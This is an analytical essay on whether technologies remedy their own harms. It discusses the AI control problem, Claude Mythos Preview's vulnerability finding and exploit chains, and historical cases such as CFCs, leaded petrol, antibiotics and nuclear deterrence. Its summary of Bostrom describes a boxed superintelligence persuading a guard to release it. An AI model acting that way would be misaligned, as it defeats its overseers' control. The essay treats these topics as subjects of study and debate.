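# Can a powerful technology supply the remedies for the problems it creates?

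## What does the argument claim?

The remedy argument is that the technology which creates a problem will also supply the means of solving it. People have long argued this about technology in general, and they now argue it most fully about artificial intelligence (AI). Software security is a simple example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker can use such a flaw to break in, and a developer who learns of it can repair it. Anthropic's security researchers wrote that nobody had trained the model specifically for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, which helped with both attack and repair.

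Anthropic saw this as a reason for optimism. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to partner organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, as the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time. Whether the optimism is justified depends on whether the argument's other assumptions are true and on how strong a conclusion one wants to draw.

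### Four premises, three conclusions

For the argument to hold for any particular problem, four premises have to be true:

1. A remedy is possible.
2. The technology that causes the problem makes the remedy easier to find.
3. The remedy is in use before the harm becomes irreversible.
4. Those able to use the remedy do use it.

In this argument, a "remedy" is any tool, method or institution that prevents or repairs harm caused by a technology, so an inspection agency counts as well as a software patch.

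Most familiar problems have a remedy. A programmer, for example, can nearly always rewrite faulty code. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Michael Nielsen (2024) considers a harder case, which he calls a "recipe for ruin": simple, inexpensive instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. He suggests that some of these might be extremely difficult to defend against, whatever other technology people had. His extreme example, which he thinks implausible, is an easy method for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds self-replicating machines that are easy to build and hard to stop more plausible. The only protection against a danger of that sort would be never to develop it. Nielsen expects that someone will one day discover recipes for ruin, though he says he does not argue for this in detail.

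The second premise concerns the technology itself, not human ingenuity in general. If people solve the problem by some unrelated means, the technology that caused it didn't supply the remedy, and there is no reason to expect that it will help next time. Claude Mythos Preview fits this premise well because it finds flaws that human developers had missed, which the developers can then correct.

Once a flaw is found, someone has to write and test a correction, and then the owners of perhaps millions of machines have to install it. The deployment lag is the time between discovering a remedy and having it in use widely enough to matter, and harm can continue throughout it. The last premise can be false even when there is plenty of time, because a manufacturer may decide that an old product is not worth repairing, or a government may prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. Anthropic's count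 of thousands of flaws is strong evidence for the first two premises but weak evidence for the others, because it measures discoveries rather than repairs.

People who accept all this draw conclusions that differ in strength. The most modest is that society should use the technology as one tool among others against the problems it causes. A stronger one is that money, skilled people and early access should go to its protective uses first. Project Glasswing is a small example. The strongest is that society can rely on the technology to produce the remedies and should therefore not slow it down.

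Evidence for using a technology as one tool does not establish that society can rely on it. A tool can be worth using even if it works only some of the time. An antibiotic that cures hospital infections is worth stocking, but staff still need to wash their hands. Relying on a technology requires much stronger evidence when the harm is irreversible, because a single failure may be enough to cause lasting damage. Suppose a technology creates ten independent dangers of this kind, and each has a 95 per cent chance of a remedy being developed and used in time. The chance that all ten are remedied is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show that the overall prospect can be poor even when the record on individual problems is good.

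Examples of successful remedies are also not enough to support the advice against slowing down, because slower development delays the danger as well as the remedy. Whether a slowdown helps depends on which it delays more and on what people do with the extra time.

### Superintelligence and the control problem

The most explicit philosophical statement of the strong conclusion concerns AI, and understanding it requires a few terms. Developers train current AI models using an automatic procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs improve, rather than writing out the model's behaviour line by line. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a web browser. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can learn to match an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence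 is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all of those tasks.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Each better system would speed up work on the next, so AI might go from roughly human ability to superintelligence quickly. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It does not guarantee that those goals are good. As Nielsen points out, a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if a doomsday cult instructed it to.

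Nicholas Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) replies to *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by his fellow philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that an intelligence explosion could produce a superintelligence with almost any goal, because high intelligence does not by itself bring good aims. Even a machine with a goal that sounds kind, such as making people smile, might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. Confining the machine would also be unsafe, since it could persuade a guard to let it out. Bostrom wanted human-level AI delayed until someone had worked out how to control what a superintelligence would do, which he called the "control problem".

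Agar grants that nobody has. He first separates two claims that he thinks Bostrom conflates. The first is that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence that forms the goal of wiping out humanity, and that people could then do little about it. The second is only that if a superintelligence formed that goal, people could do little about it. Agar says that Bostrom's imagined contests between human guards and a cunning machine support the second claim, but that only the first would be a reason for delay.

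Agar then divides unsolved technological problems into two classes. The first contains problems that people can rationally expect to solve, usually because an existing trend shows where the solution will come from. His example is the range of electric cars. In 2015 the best performer, a Tesla Model S, travelled 435 kilometres on a single charge. Nobody might yet have known how to make a battery good for 600 kilometres, but designers only had to continue the kind of work they were already doing. City planners deciding where to put charging stations could sensibly assume that batteries would improve. Agar adds that this expectation is no guarantee, since an unknown physical law might prevent the improvement.

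The other class holds problems for which no such expectation is reasonable. Agar's example is fetching a live *Tyrannosaurus* from the Cretaceous. Time travel may break no law of physics, but no existing trend leads towards it, and it would be odd to start building cages for large carnivorous dinosaurs on the assumption that a time machine will soon be ready. Agar classes the control problem firmly with the batteries. In his words, "The same technological trends that generate the problem solve it." He expects further work on AI to supply the answer, so delaying that work would only delay the solution.

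Agar bases this on how he expects machines to acquire agency, which he defines as the ability to form plans about the world and carry them out. Agency comes in degrees. Computers had mastered chess while still struggling with tasks any adult finds easy, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar calls such systems "clumsy agents", and he expects the first autonomous machines to be clumsy too. If one of them developed a harmful aim, it would pursue it badly and people would notice. An AI built to study cancer that adopted the goal of causing it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Programmers, with help from AI systems that lack autonomy, could then correct the fault and try again. Developers would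 raise their machines much as parents raise children, but with access to the code. As the machines grew more capable, a community of them would also restrain any that misbehaved.

Agar accepts that some risk of extinction remains and thinks the benefits justify it. He compares this to a morning jog, which slightly raises a person's chance of dying that day but is still sensible for most healthy people. He weighs the possible gains from AI, such as a system that learns which treatments work on which cancers, against a danger he considers very improbable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a jogger risks their own life for their own benefit, whereas AI developers would be accepting a risk on behalf of everybody, including people who never agreed to it.

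### Batteries and agents

The comparison with batteries has its own weakness. Battery designers are trying to improve range, so progress in their work is progress on the problem. AI research is making systems more capable, which is what would make a superintelligence hard to control, so Agar needs some reason to think that control will improve as well. Drivers can cope with a better battery coming five years late by recharging more often, but if a solution to the control problem comes after the first system that needs it, there may be no second attempt. A rational expectation of an eventual solution therefore supports the first two premises but not the third. Agar's account of clumsy agents has to support the third, because it is his reason for thinking there will be time.

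Ten years later, that account has proved only partly right. Agents in 2026 are very different from Watson. They form plans and carry them out, at least inside computers. According to Anthropic's technical report, as quoted by Willison, Claude Mythos Preview wrote an attack on a web browser that linked four vulnerabilities and escaped two layers of protection, one in the browser and one in the operating system. It also found ways, without human help, to gain higher privileges on Linux and other systems.

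Agency did come in degrees, which supports Agar's argument. Developers built many generations of weaker systems before this one, and had the chance to study and correct each of them. Anthropic learned through testing what its model could do, and chose which partners would use it. Such results measure how well the model performs a task that people have set, and don't show that it has hostile aims.

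Agar's safeguard depends on people seeing a dangerous ability while the machine is still bad at it, which is harder when abilities improve in large steps. Anthropic ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into software projects and graded the results from tier 1, the least serious, to tier 5, complete control of how the program runs. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each managed a single crash at tier 3 and nothing above it. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten separate targets, all fully patched. People have little time to notice an ability early if nobody set out to create it and it goes from almost nothing to full success between one model and the next.

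He also tied agency closely to bodily skill, which made sense when the obvious machine agents were floor-cleaning robots. Software agents have since become effective without physical skills, and much of the world's important equipment can be attacked remotely. His hope that programmers would simply rewrite the offending lines of code also looks less realistic now, because a trained model usually has no such lines. Developers have to retrain the system and check whether the unwanted behaviour has gone.

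Agar said that people should worry about malevolent humans gaining control of hugely knowledgeable but clumsy machines. In computer security, that worry now applies to machines that are no longer clumsy. The evidence of 2026 therefore weakens his reason for thinking that people can count on having time to solve the control problem, and his advice against delay rests on that reason. The evidence does not refute his view that the problem can be solved.

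### No cure, or a cure for everything

Agar's prediction is about one problem, but two other writers took nearly opposite general positions. In 1955 the business magazine *Fortune* ran a series on what America would be like in 1980. Most of the contributors were cheerful, but The Free Press singles out an article by the mathematician John von Neumann as different. Von Neumann was a pioneer of the computer and by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

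Von Neumann begins *Can We Survive Technology?* by explaining how industrial societies had coped so far. He argues that faster machines and communications mostly made activities larger rather than quicker, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. For about two centuries, societies absorbed the resulting tensions by spreading over more territory and joining into bigger political units. By the middle of the twentieth century, the effects of technology had reached the size of the Earth, leaving no more room to expand. If he is right, past success is a poor guide to the future, because it depended on having that room.

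He also denies that people can keep the useful part of technology and leave the harmful part, or "separate the lions from the lambs". His main example is climate control, which he expected within a few decades. He noted that carbon dioxide from industry might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that volcanic dust could cool it by several degrees if it stayed in the stratosphere long enough. People might learn to produce such changes on purpose. But even the most constructive schemes would rely on knowledge that could also be used for climatic warfare. This is a problem for the remedy argument, because a remedy powerful enough to steer the weather of whole continents is itself a new danger.

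Von Neumann also argues against prohibition. The branches of science are so intertwined that stopping one would in the long run mean stopping them all. A ban would have to hold worldwide, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if the world had already settled its international problems. He thinks restraint is contrary to the whole spirit of the industrial age, too. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, introducing the essay in a post also titled *Can we survive technology?*, takes him to see no hope for differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. The text partly supports this reading. Von Neumann allows that military secrecy could gain a few useful years, but objects that any separation of dangerous technology from the rest would have to last. Someone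 who wants only a head start for protective technologies can accept everything he says about permanence and still favor the policy.

Von Neumann concludes that "for progress there is no cure" and that the only safety left is relative, achieved through "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He rules out a general cure but leaves room for particular remedies. He finds some hope in humanity's having come through similar tests before, but doubts whether the adjustments can come fast enough. In a separate piece on atomic defence, he raised the same concern in military terms, arguing that knowing a counter to each of an enemy's fifty tricks is not enough unless one can apply it almost as soon as the trick appears.

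In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) lists von Neumann among the "patron saints" of his outlook but takes the opposite view. He holds the conclusion about reliance without qualification, believing that more technology can solve every material problem, including those that technology has caused. He describes AI as a "universal problem solver" and holds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. If an AI is prevented from existing, he calls the deaths it would have averted "a form of murder".

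The best part of his case is its explanation of how remedies arise. A problem that hurts people creates demand for a solution. Inventors can see that demand in rising prices and profit by meeting it, so nobody has to foresee the remedy or plan for it. That would explain both why remedies appear and why people adopt them. The mechanism works less well when the people harmed are not party to the sale. Someone living downwind of a factory is neither its customer nor its supplier, so the harm to that person doesn't raise any price unless a law or a court forces it to.

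Andreessen's list of past successes does not quite fit his claim either, because technology did not create the problems on it. He names starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation, pandemics and poverty, with answers such as the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yield crops), electric light and vaccines. He comes closer in an earlier post, from June 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he agreed there that AI makes cybercrime and other harmful acts easier, and he proposed countering faked content with new systems that would let people verify themselves and genuine material. Such systems may well be possible, but the proposal leaves open who would adopt them and how soon.

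The manifesto does address one large problem that technology created, damage to the natural environment, and its chief remedy is nuclear fission. Andreessen recalls that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, which the country did not build. He blames the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until there is good evidence of its safety, and he wants to remove such obstacles. Even if he is right about fission and about why the plants weren't built, the remedy in his example existed for decades while the people able to use it held back. More technology would not have changed that, because the obstacle he describes was political.

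## Did earlier technologies supply the remedies for the harm they did?

Alvin Weinberg thought engineers could often get around political obstacles like the one Andreessen complains of. Weinberg directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*).

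Weinberg (1966) argued in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that social problems exist because many people behave in harmful ways, so solving them means persuading all those people to change. He thought engineering solutions required far fewer decisions. A safer car protects drunk drivers even if they ignore warnings. A woman decides only once to accept an intrauterine device, but must decide every day to take the contraceptive pill. Weinberg also expected huge nuclear desalination plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, so that nobody would have to use less water. Desalination spread, but mostly without nuclear power.

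Weinberg conceded to his critics that technological fixes tend to be incomplete, that they often replace one social problem with another, and that putting one into effect takes social action. He thought their main benefit was to gain time. We can check how much time they gain, and what damage happens meanwhile, by looking at technologies whose harms are now well documented.

### Refrigerants and the ozone layer

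Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, began as a remedy for the danger of early household refrigerators, which ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide that could poison people when they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found this family of compounds, which were neither flammable nor very toxic. Manufacturers later also used them in air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foams.

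CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there splits chlorine atoms off the CFC molecules. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then repeat the process, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone shields the ground from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this mechanism in 1974, 46 years after Midgley's discovery. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole".

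Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs, on 16 September 1987. It is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The first version required only partial cuts. Later amendments ended nearly all CFC production, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest.

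The chemical companies that made CFCs also made many of the substitutes, mainly under the threat of regulation, so the technology supplied part of its own remedy. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when further American restrictions looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986 as an international agreement came closer. The warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer came from atmospheric chemists, not the refrigeration industry.

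Recovery is slow because the old gases stay in the air for decades. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the hole appeared. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, 79 years after the treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated, using a modelled comparison with a world that never controlled CFCs, that the protocol will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

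A single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026). Researchers at the US agencies NASA and NOAA blamed an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold Antarctic air. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases had stayed at their peak levels. The same researchers now expect recovery in the 2070s, somewhat later than the WMO date.

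The substitutes caused a problem of their own. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, 29 years after the original treaty, governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to phase them down. That should avoid between 0.3 and 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). HFCs were still an improvement, since the most common CFCs cause several times more warming per kilogram than the most common HFCs. Some of the newest refrigerants avoid most of the warming but break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which persists in water.

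The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that the actual emissions are large enough to be delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

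### Leaded petrol

Midgley was also responsible for leaded petrol. Petrol engines of the 1920s were prone to "knock", in which part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment, wasting power and damaging the engine. In 1921 he found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped it, and motorists could buy the treated fuel from 1923.

People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and an early warning about tetraethyl lead came in October 1924, when five workers died after exposure to it at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The US Surgeon General called a conference the next year, and a committee later found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further study, which the government largely left to scientists funded by the industry. For about forty years, those scientists treated the lead levels in ordinary people as natural and harmless. The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged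 this in 1965 with evidence that industry had raised the amount of lead in people's bodies to many times its natural level.

A remedy existed from the start, because Midgley himself had shown that ethanol reduced knock. Refiners later learned to make petrol that needed no additive. The United States began to move away from lead because of a law about other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded fuel from the mid-1970s. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90 per cent in 1985 and 1986, and a ban for road vehicles followed in 1996.

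Removing lead from petrol brought a quick benefit that was easy to measure. Average lead in Americans' blood fell by 78 per cent between surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, although the removal of lead solder from food cans also helped. The rest of the world took longer. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. The United Nations Environment Programme said the worldwide phase-out would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

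None of this reversed the harm already done. Lead damages the developing brain, and children don't regain the mental ability they lost when lead is removed from petrol. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. The remedy came too late for those people, even though someone had known of one before they were born. Leaded petrol therefore satisfies the argument's first two premises fairly well but badly fails the third and fourth.

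### Antibiotic resistance

With CFCs and lead, people could replace the harmful substance and wait. That doesn't work for antibiotic resistance, because using the remedy makes it less effective. An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply, and bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another.

Scientists also knew early on that bacteria could resist penicillin. In 1940, before doctors had the drug in any quantity, Ernst Chain and Edward Abraham described a bacterial enzyme that destroys it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless dosing would breed resistant microbes. By the late 1940s, more than half of the *Staphylococcus* infections in some London hospitals no longer responded to penicillin.

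For a time, new antibiotics supplied the remedy for resistance to older ones. Researchers found most of the main classes between the 1940s and the 1960s, and when one drug began to fail, doctors could usually switch to another. But bacteria became resistant to each replacement too. Chemists designed methicillin to withstand the enzyme that destroys penicillin, and British doctors began using it in about 1960. Researchers reported strains resistant to it in 1961.

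New antibiotics have since arrived much more slowly, and the market gives companies little reason to develop them. Doctors sensibly keep a new antibiotic in reserve, so it sells badly when it is most valuable. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic, plazomicin, in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Andreessen's account of how demand produces remedies does not work here, because the people who most need the drug are future patients. Britain has responded by paying companies a fixed annual fee for certain antibiotics, however much its hospitals use.

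A 2024 study in *The Lancet* estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and forecast 39 million between 2025 and 2050. These figures come from models, since many countries keep poor records. Even so, antibiotics have saved far more people than resistance has killed. Without them, resistance would hardly matter, but ordinary infections would kill far more people. Better sanitation, vaccines and limits on prescribing all slow the spread of resistance. Since 2006, the European Union has banned the use of antibiotics to make livestock grow faster. More than eighty years after the first warning, people are managing resistance with mixed success, and nobody has a permanent cure.

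### Nuclear weapons

Weinberg's boldest claim was that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a technological fix for war. Religious teachers had failed to make people peaceful, he argued, but the bomb left governments with no rational alternative to peace. On this view, the bomb remedies the danger it creates, because fear of retaliation keeps governments from using it.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, which killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. This is consistent with Weinberg's claim, but it could also owe a good deal to luck. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Weinberg himself described the peace as metastable, meaning that it holds against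 small disturbances but may collapse under a large one. He wanted shelters and other civil defence to make it more stable.

Technology has been most useful for checking what governments do. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, after years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Satellites later let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos, which made limits on missiles practical from 1972. A worldwide network of seismic, sound and radiation sensors, set up to support the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. Part of this monitoring equipment came from nuclear science, but much of it came from seismology and space flight.

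Verification helps only when governments want an agreement. The 1996 test-ban treaty is still not in force because several countries that must ratify it have not done so. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, although the satellites used to monitor those forces still work. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but political change at the end of the Cold War explains more of that fall than any monitoring instrument does.

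Nobody has built a reliable defence against nuclear missiles. The United States opened an anti-missile site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months. Its present system against long-range missiles has hit the target in little more than half of its intercept tests, even though the crews knew far more about the incoming missile than they would in a war. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 2022 that no such system had proved effective against a realistic attack. After eighty years, nuclear technology has given people ways to monitor the danger and reasons to avoid it, but no reliable way to stop an attack after launch.

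### When a fix works

Philosophers have objected to technological fixes almost since Weinberg named them. As Johnston (2018) explains in *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All*, Arne Naess thought such fixes frame problems narrowly and favour existing ways of life, and Alan Drengson thought a short-term fix can hide the source of a larger problem. One of Weinberg's examples supports these objections. He argued that cigarette filters were obviously better than laws or health campaigns against smoking. Smokers drew harder on filtered cigarettes and went on getting lung cancer, while taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free buildings reduced smoking.

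Fixes can create new problems, as HFCs and antibiotics did. That alone is not enough reason to reject either one. A fix is worthwhile if the problem it creates is smaller and easier to correct than the one it solves. HFCs pass that test, but it is harder to apply in advance. In 1928, for example, nobody was measuring stratospheric ozone to see what CFCs might do to it.

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to give policymakers something more exact in *Nature* in 2008. Their three rules, as Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets them out, are these:

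1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge the results by clear and largely uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists.

Their model case is vaccination. A vaccine deals with nearly everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Schools have no equivalent tool for teaching children to read. A method that succeeds with one teacher may fail with another, and after a century of work researchers have not found a method that is plainly best.

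Replacing CFCs fits the rules well. A refrigerant without chlorine cannot supply the chlorine that destroys ozone, scientists can measure the gases in the air, and engineers already had a working refrigerator to adapt. But the second rule worked only as well as the criterion people chose, and HFCs passed a test that covered damage to ozone but did not cover warming.

Unleaded petrol looks just as suitable, yet it took half a century to become widely available. The second rule explains part of the delay, since the industry's scientists kept the meaning of blood-lead measurements in dispute until the 1960s. The rules don't explain the rest. They help predict whether a remedy will work once people adopt it, but a company that profits from the existing product may have good reason to prevent its adoption.

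A new antibiotic meets all three rules as a cure for one patient's infection, but it fails the first as a remedy for resistance, because the drug does not control how doctors prescribe it or how bacteria evolve. Missile defence does worse. The interceptor only partly determines whether an attack is stopped, because an opponent can add decoys or more missiles, and nobody can test the system under realistic conditions without a war. Monitoring for nuclear tests is much more promising by these rules, because an explosion shakes the ground even if the government that set it off wants to hide it.

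Rules that fit known cases can still predict badly. *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, by Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, argues that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no sound theory behind him and no standard device to improve, so he broke at least two of them. The paper recommends using the rules to screen out poor options. Experts score a technology from 0 to 1 on each rule, and a formula combines the three scores into one measure of promise. A score of 0 on any rule makes the total 0. This guards against wishful thinking, but it might also have ruled out Volta's battery. When a technology fails the rules, there is therefore good reason not to count on a remedy, but less reason to stop looking for one.

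### From the record to the future

It is unclear how much this history shows about dangers that have not yet appeared, partly because writers choose the cases. They often cite the ozone layer because it was dramatic and ended fairly well, and leaded petrol because it was dramatic and went badly for so long. Quiet successes, such as the safety valves that stopped steam boilers exploding, get less attention. The selection could therefore make remedies look more or less successful than they were. Estimating the success rate fairly would require a list of harms drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

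Even a perfect record of remedies would not comfortably rule out a high failure rate. Suppose people had faced 20 independent dangers of the same kind and remedied every one in time. If the chance of failure were 14 per cent each time, they would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of 20 successes in a row (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). That failure rate is far too high for a danger that people have only one chance to remedy.

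Dangers that could end humanity raise a further problem, survivorship bias. People can look back only on a history in which humanity survived, whether the chance of surviving was 99 per cent or 10 per cent. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, where "anthropic" refers to the existence of observers. Philosophers disagree about how far people should discount their own survival as evidence. The bias does not affect smaller disasters, which leave plenty of people to record them, so the histories of lead and antibiotics are sound evidence about harms of that size. Near misses such as Petrov's false alarm can also be observed, and they suggest that the world has avoided nuclear war partly through luck.

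Most past harms also left time for correction, and this too was partly luck. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If the industry had based its refrigerants on bromine, he said, there might have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it. Nobody at General Motors chose chlorine to protect the stratosphere. Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, this kind of luck could run out, because some discovery may devastate civilisation by default.

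An optimist can grant all this and reply that repeated success is still evidence. The economist Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that human ingenuity solves problems, and that it grows with the number of people and with what they know. If so, the important pattern is that people in very different fields have kept finding remedies. We would expect far more of the smaller, visible harms to have gone uncorrected if humans were generally bad at finding them, and survivorship bias cannot explain why so many were corrected. People also learn from one case to the next. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, and when the substitutes turned out to warm the planet, they amended the treaty instead of starting again. Sceptics who follow von Neumann will say that earlier societies had more room for their mistakes, but ozone depletion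 was a global problem and countries dealt with it together.

This counts against the view that the next problem will be insoluble, but it gives less support to the remedy argument, whose second premise is about the harmful technology itself. Atmospheric chemists found the danger of CFCs, a geochemist exposed the scale of lead pollution, and seismologists learned to detect secret bomb tests. Governments then had to make companies, or one another, act on these findings. Where no authority could do so, as with antibiotic use worldwide, the remedy has remained partial even though scientists understood the problem from the beginning.

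## Does faster progress bring the remedy before the harm?

Lead and CFCs did damage for decades before governments acted. Research then moved only as fast as people could do it, and AI may make it much faster. That would bring both remedies and new harms sooner, so the benefit depends on how AI changes the time between a harm and its remedy.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates as long as the world stays in a given condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, since the chance of a strike by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029 as long as nobody can deflect them. A step risk comes from passing from one condition to another, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and taking longer over the step does not generally make the risk larger or smaller. State risks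 therefore give people a reason to hurry towards a safer condition, but step risks generally give them no reason to hurry or to wait.

Most real choices involve both state risk and step risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world faces a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year until it has a safe superintelligence, which would end that risk. Getting there takes 100 years at the present pace, or 10 years if progress is ten times faster. The chance of catastrophe during the wait is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18 per cent, on the slow path and about 2 per cent on the fast one. Suppose also that a century of preparation reduces the slow path's step risk to 5 per cent. The chance of surviving both the wait and the step is then 0.82 × 0.95, or about 78 per cent. The fast path is safer overall only if its step risk is below about 21 per cent.

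Moving faster could therefore quadruple the step risk and still be worthwhile. But this result depends heavily on the state risk. If the state risk were 0.02 per cent a year instead of 0.2, the fast path would be worthwhile only if its step risk stayed below about 7 per cent.

Bostrom used the distinction to argue about the order in which technologies should arrive. Suppose that superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things atom by atom, are both on the way. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to deal with its dangers unaided, and they still face the step to superintelligence afterwards. If superintelligence comes first and is safe, it can help them deal with nanotechnology, so they face only one great danger unaided. This argument extends the remedy argument to one technology supplying remedies for others, but it offers no help with the dangers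 of superintelligence itself.

Wanting one technology to arrive before another is also different from wanting faster progress. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before other very dangerous technologies, but he also wanted people to have more time to solve the control problem. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. This was partly because he judged the risk of remaining in a world without superintelligence (a state risk) to be low compared with the risk of creating it (a step risk).

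Kenzi Amodei questions that judgement in the same notes. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must usually stop life from getting that far. A runaway superintelligence would also spread visibly, so it is probably not the obstacle. Some other danger may therefore lie ahead of humanity, perhaps before superintelligence arrives. This is weak evidence, because the obstacle could just as well be in the past, such as the origin of life.

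Natural disasters alone can't make the state risk large. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. A state risk near the one in the example would have to come from things people have made, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. The case for hurrying is therefore strongest for someone who already thinks existing technology is very dangerous.

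### When only the research speeds up

The example above assumed that faster progress brings the same events in the same order. A second invented example shows how the order can change. An attack needs 12 years of research. Its remedy needs 8 years of research and then 3 years of deployment (manufacture, approval and installation).

| | Research at normal speed | Research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
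| Remedy discovered | 8 years | 0.8 years |
| Remedy in wide use | 11 years | 3.8 years |
| Attack possible | 12 years | 1.2 years |

At normal speed, the remedy is in use a year before anyone can carry out the attack. If research is ten times faster and deployment is unchanged, the attack becomes possible 2.6 years before the remedy is in use. Scientists still discover the remedy before the attack, so a comparison of discovery dates alone would miss this period of exposure.

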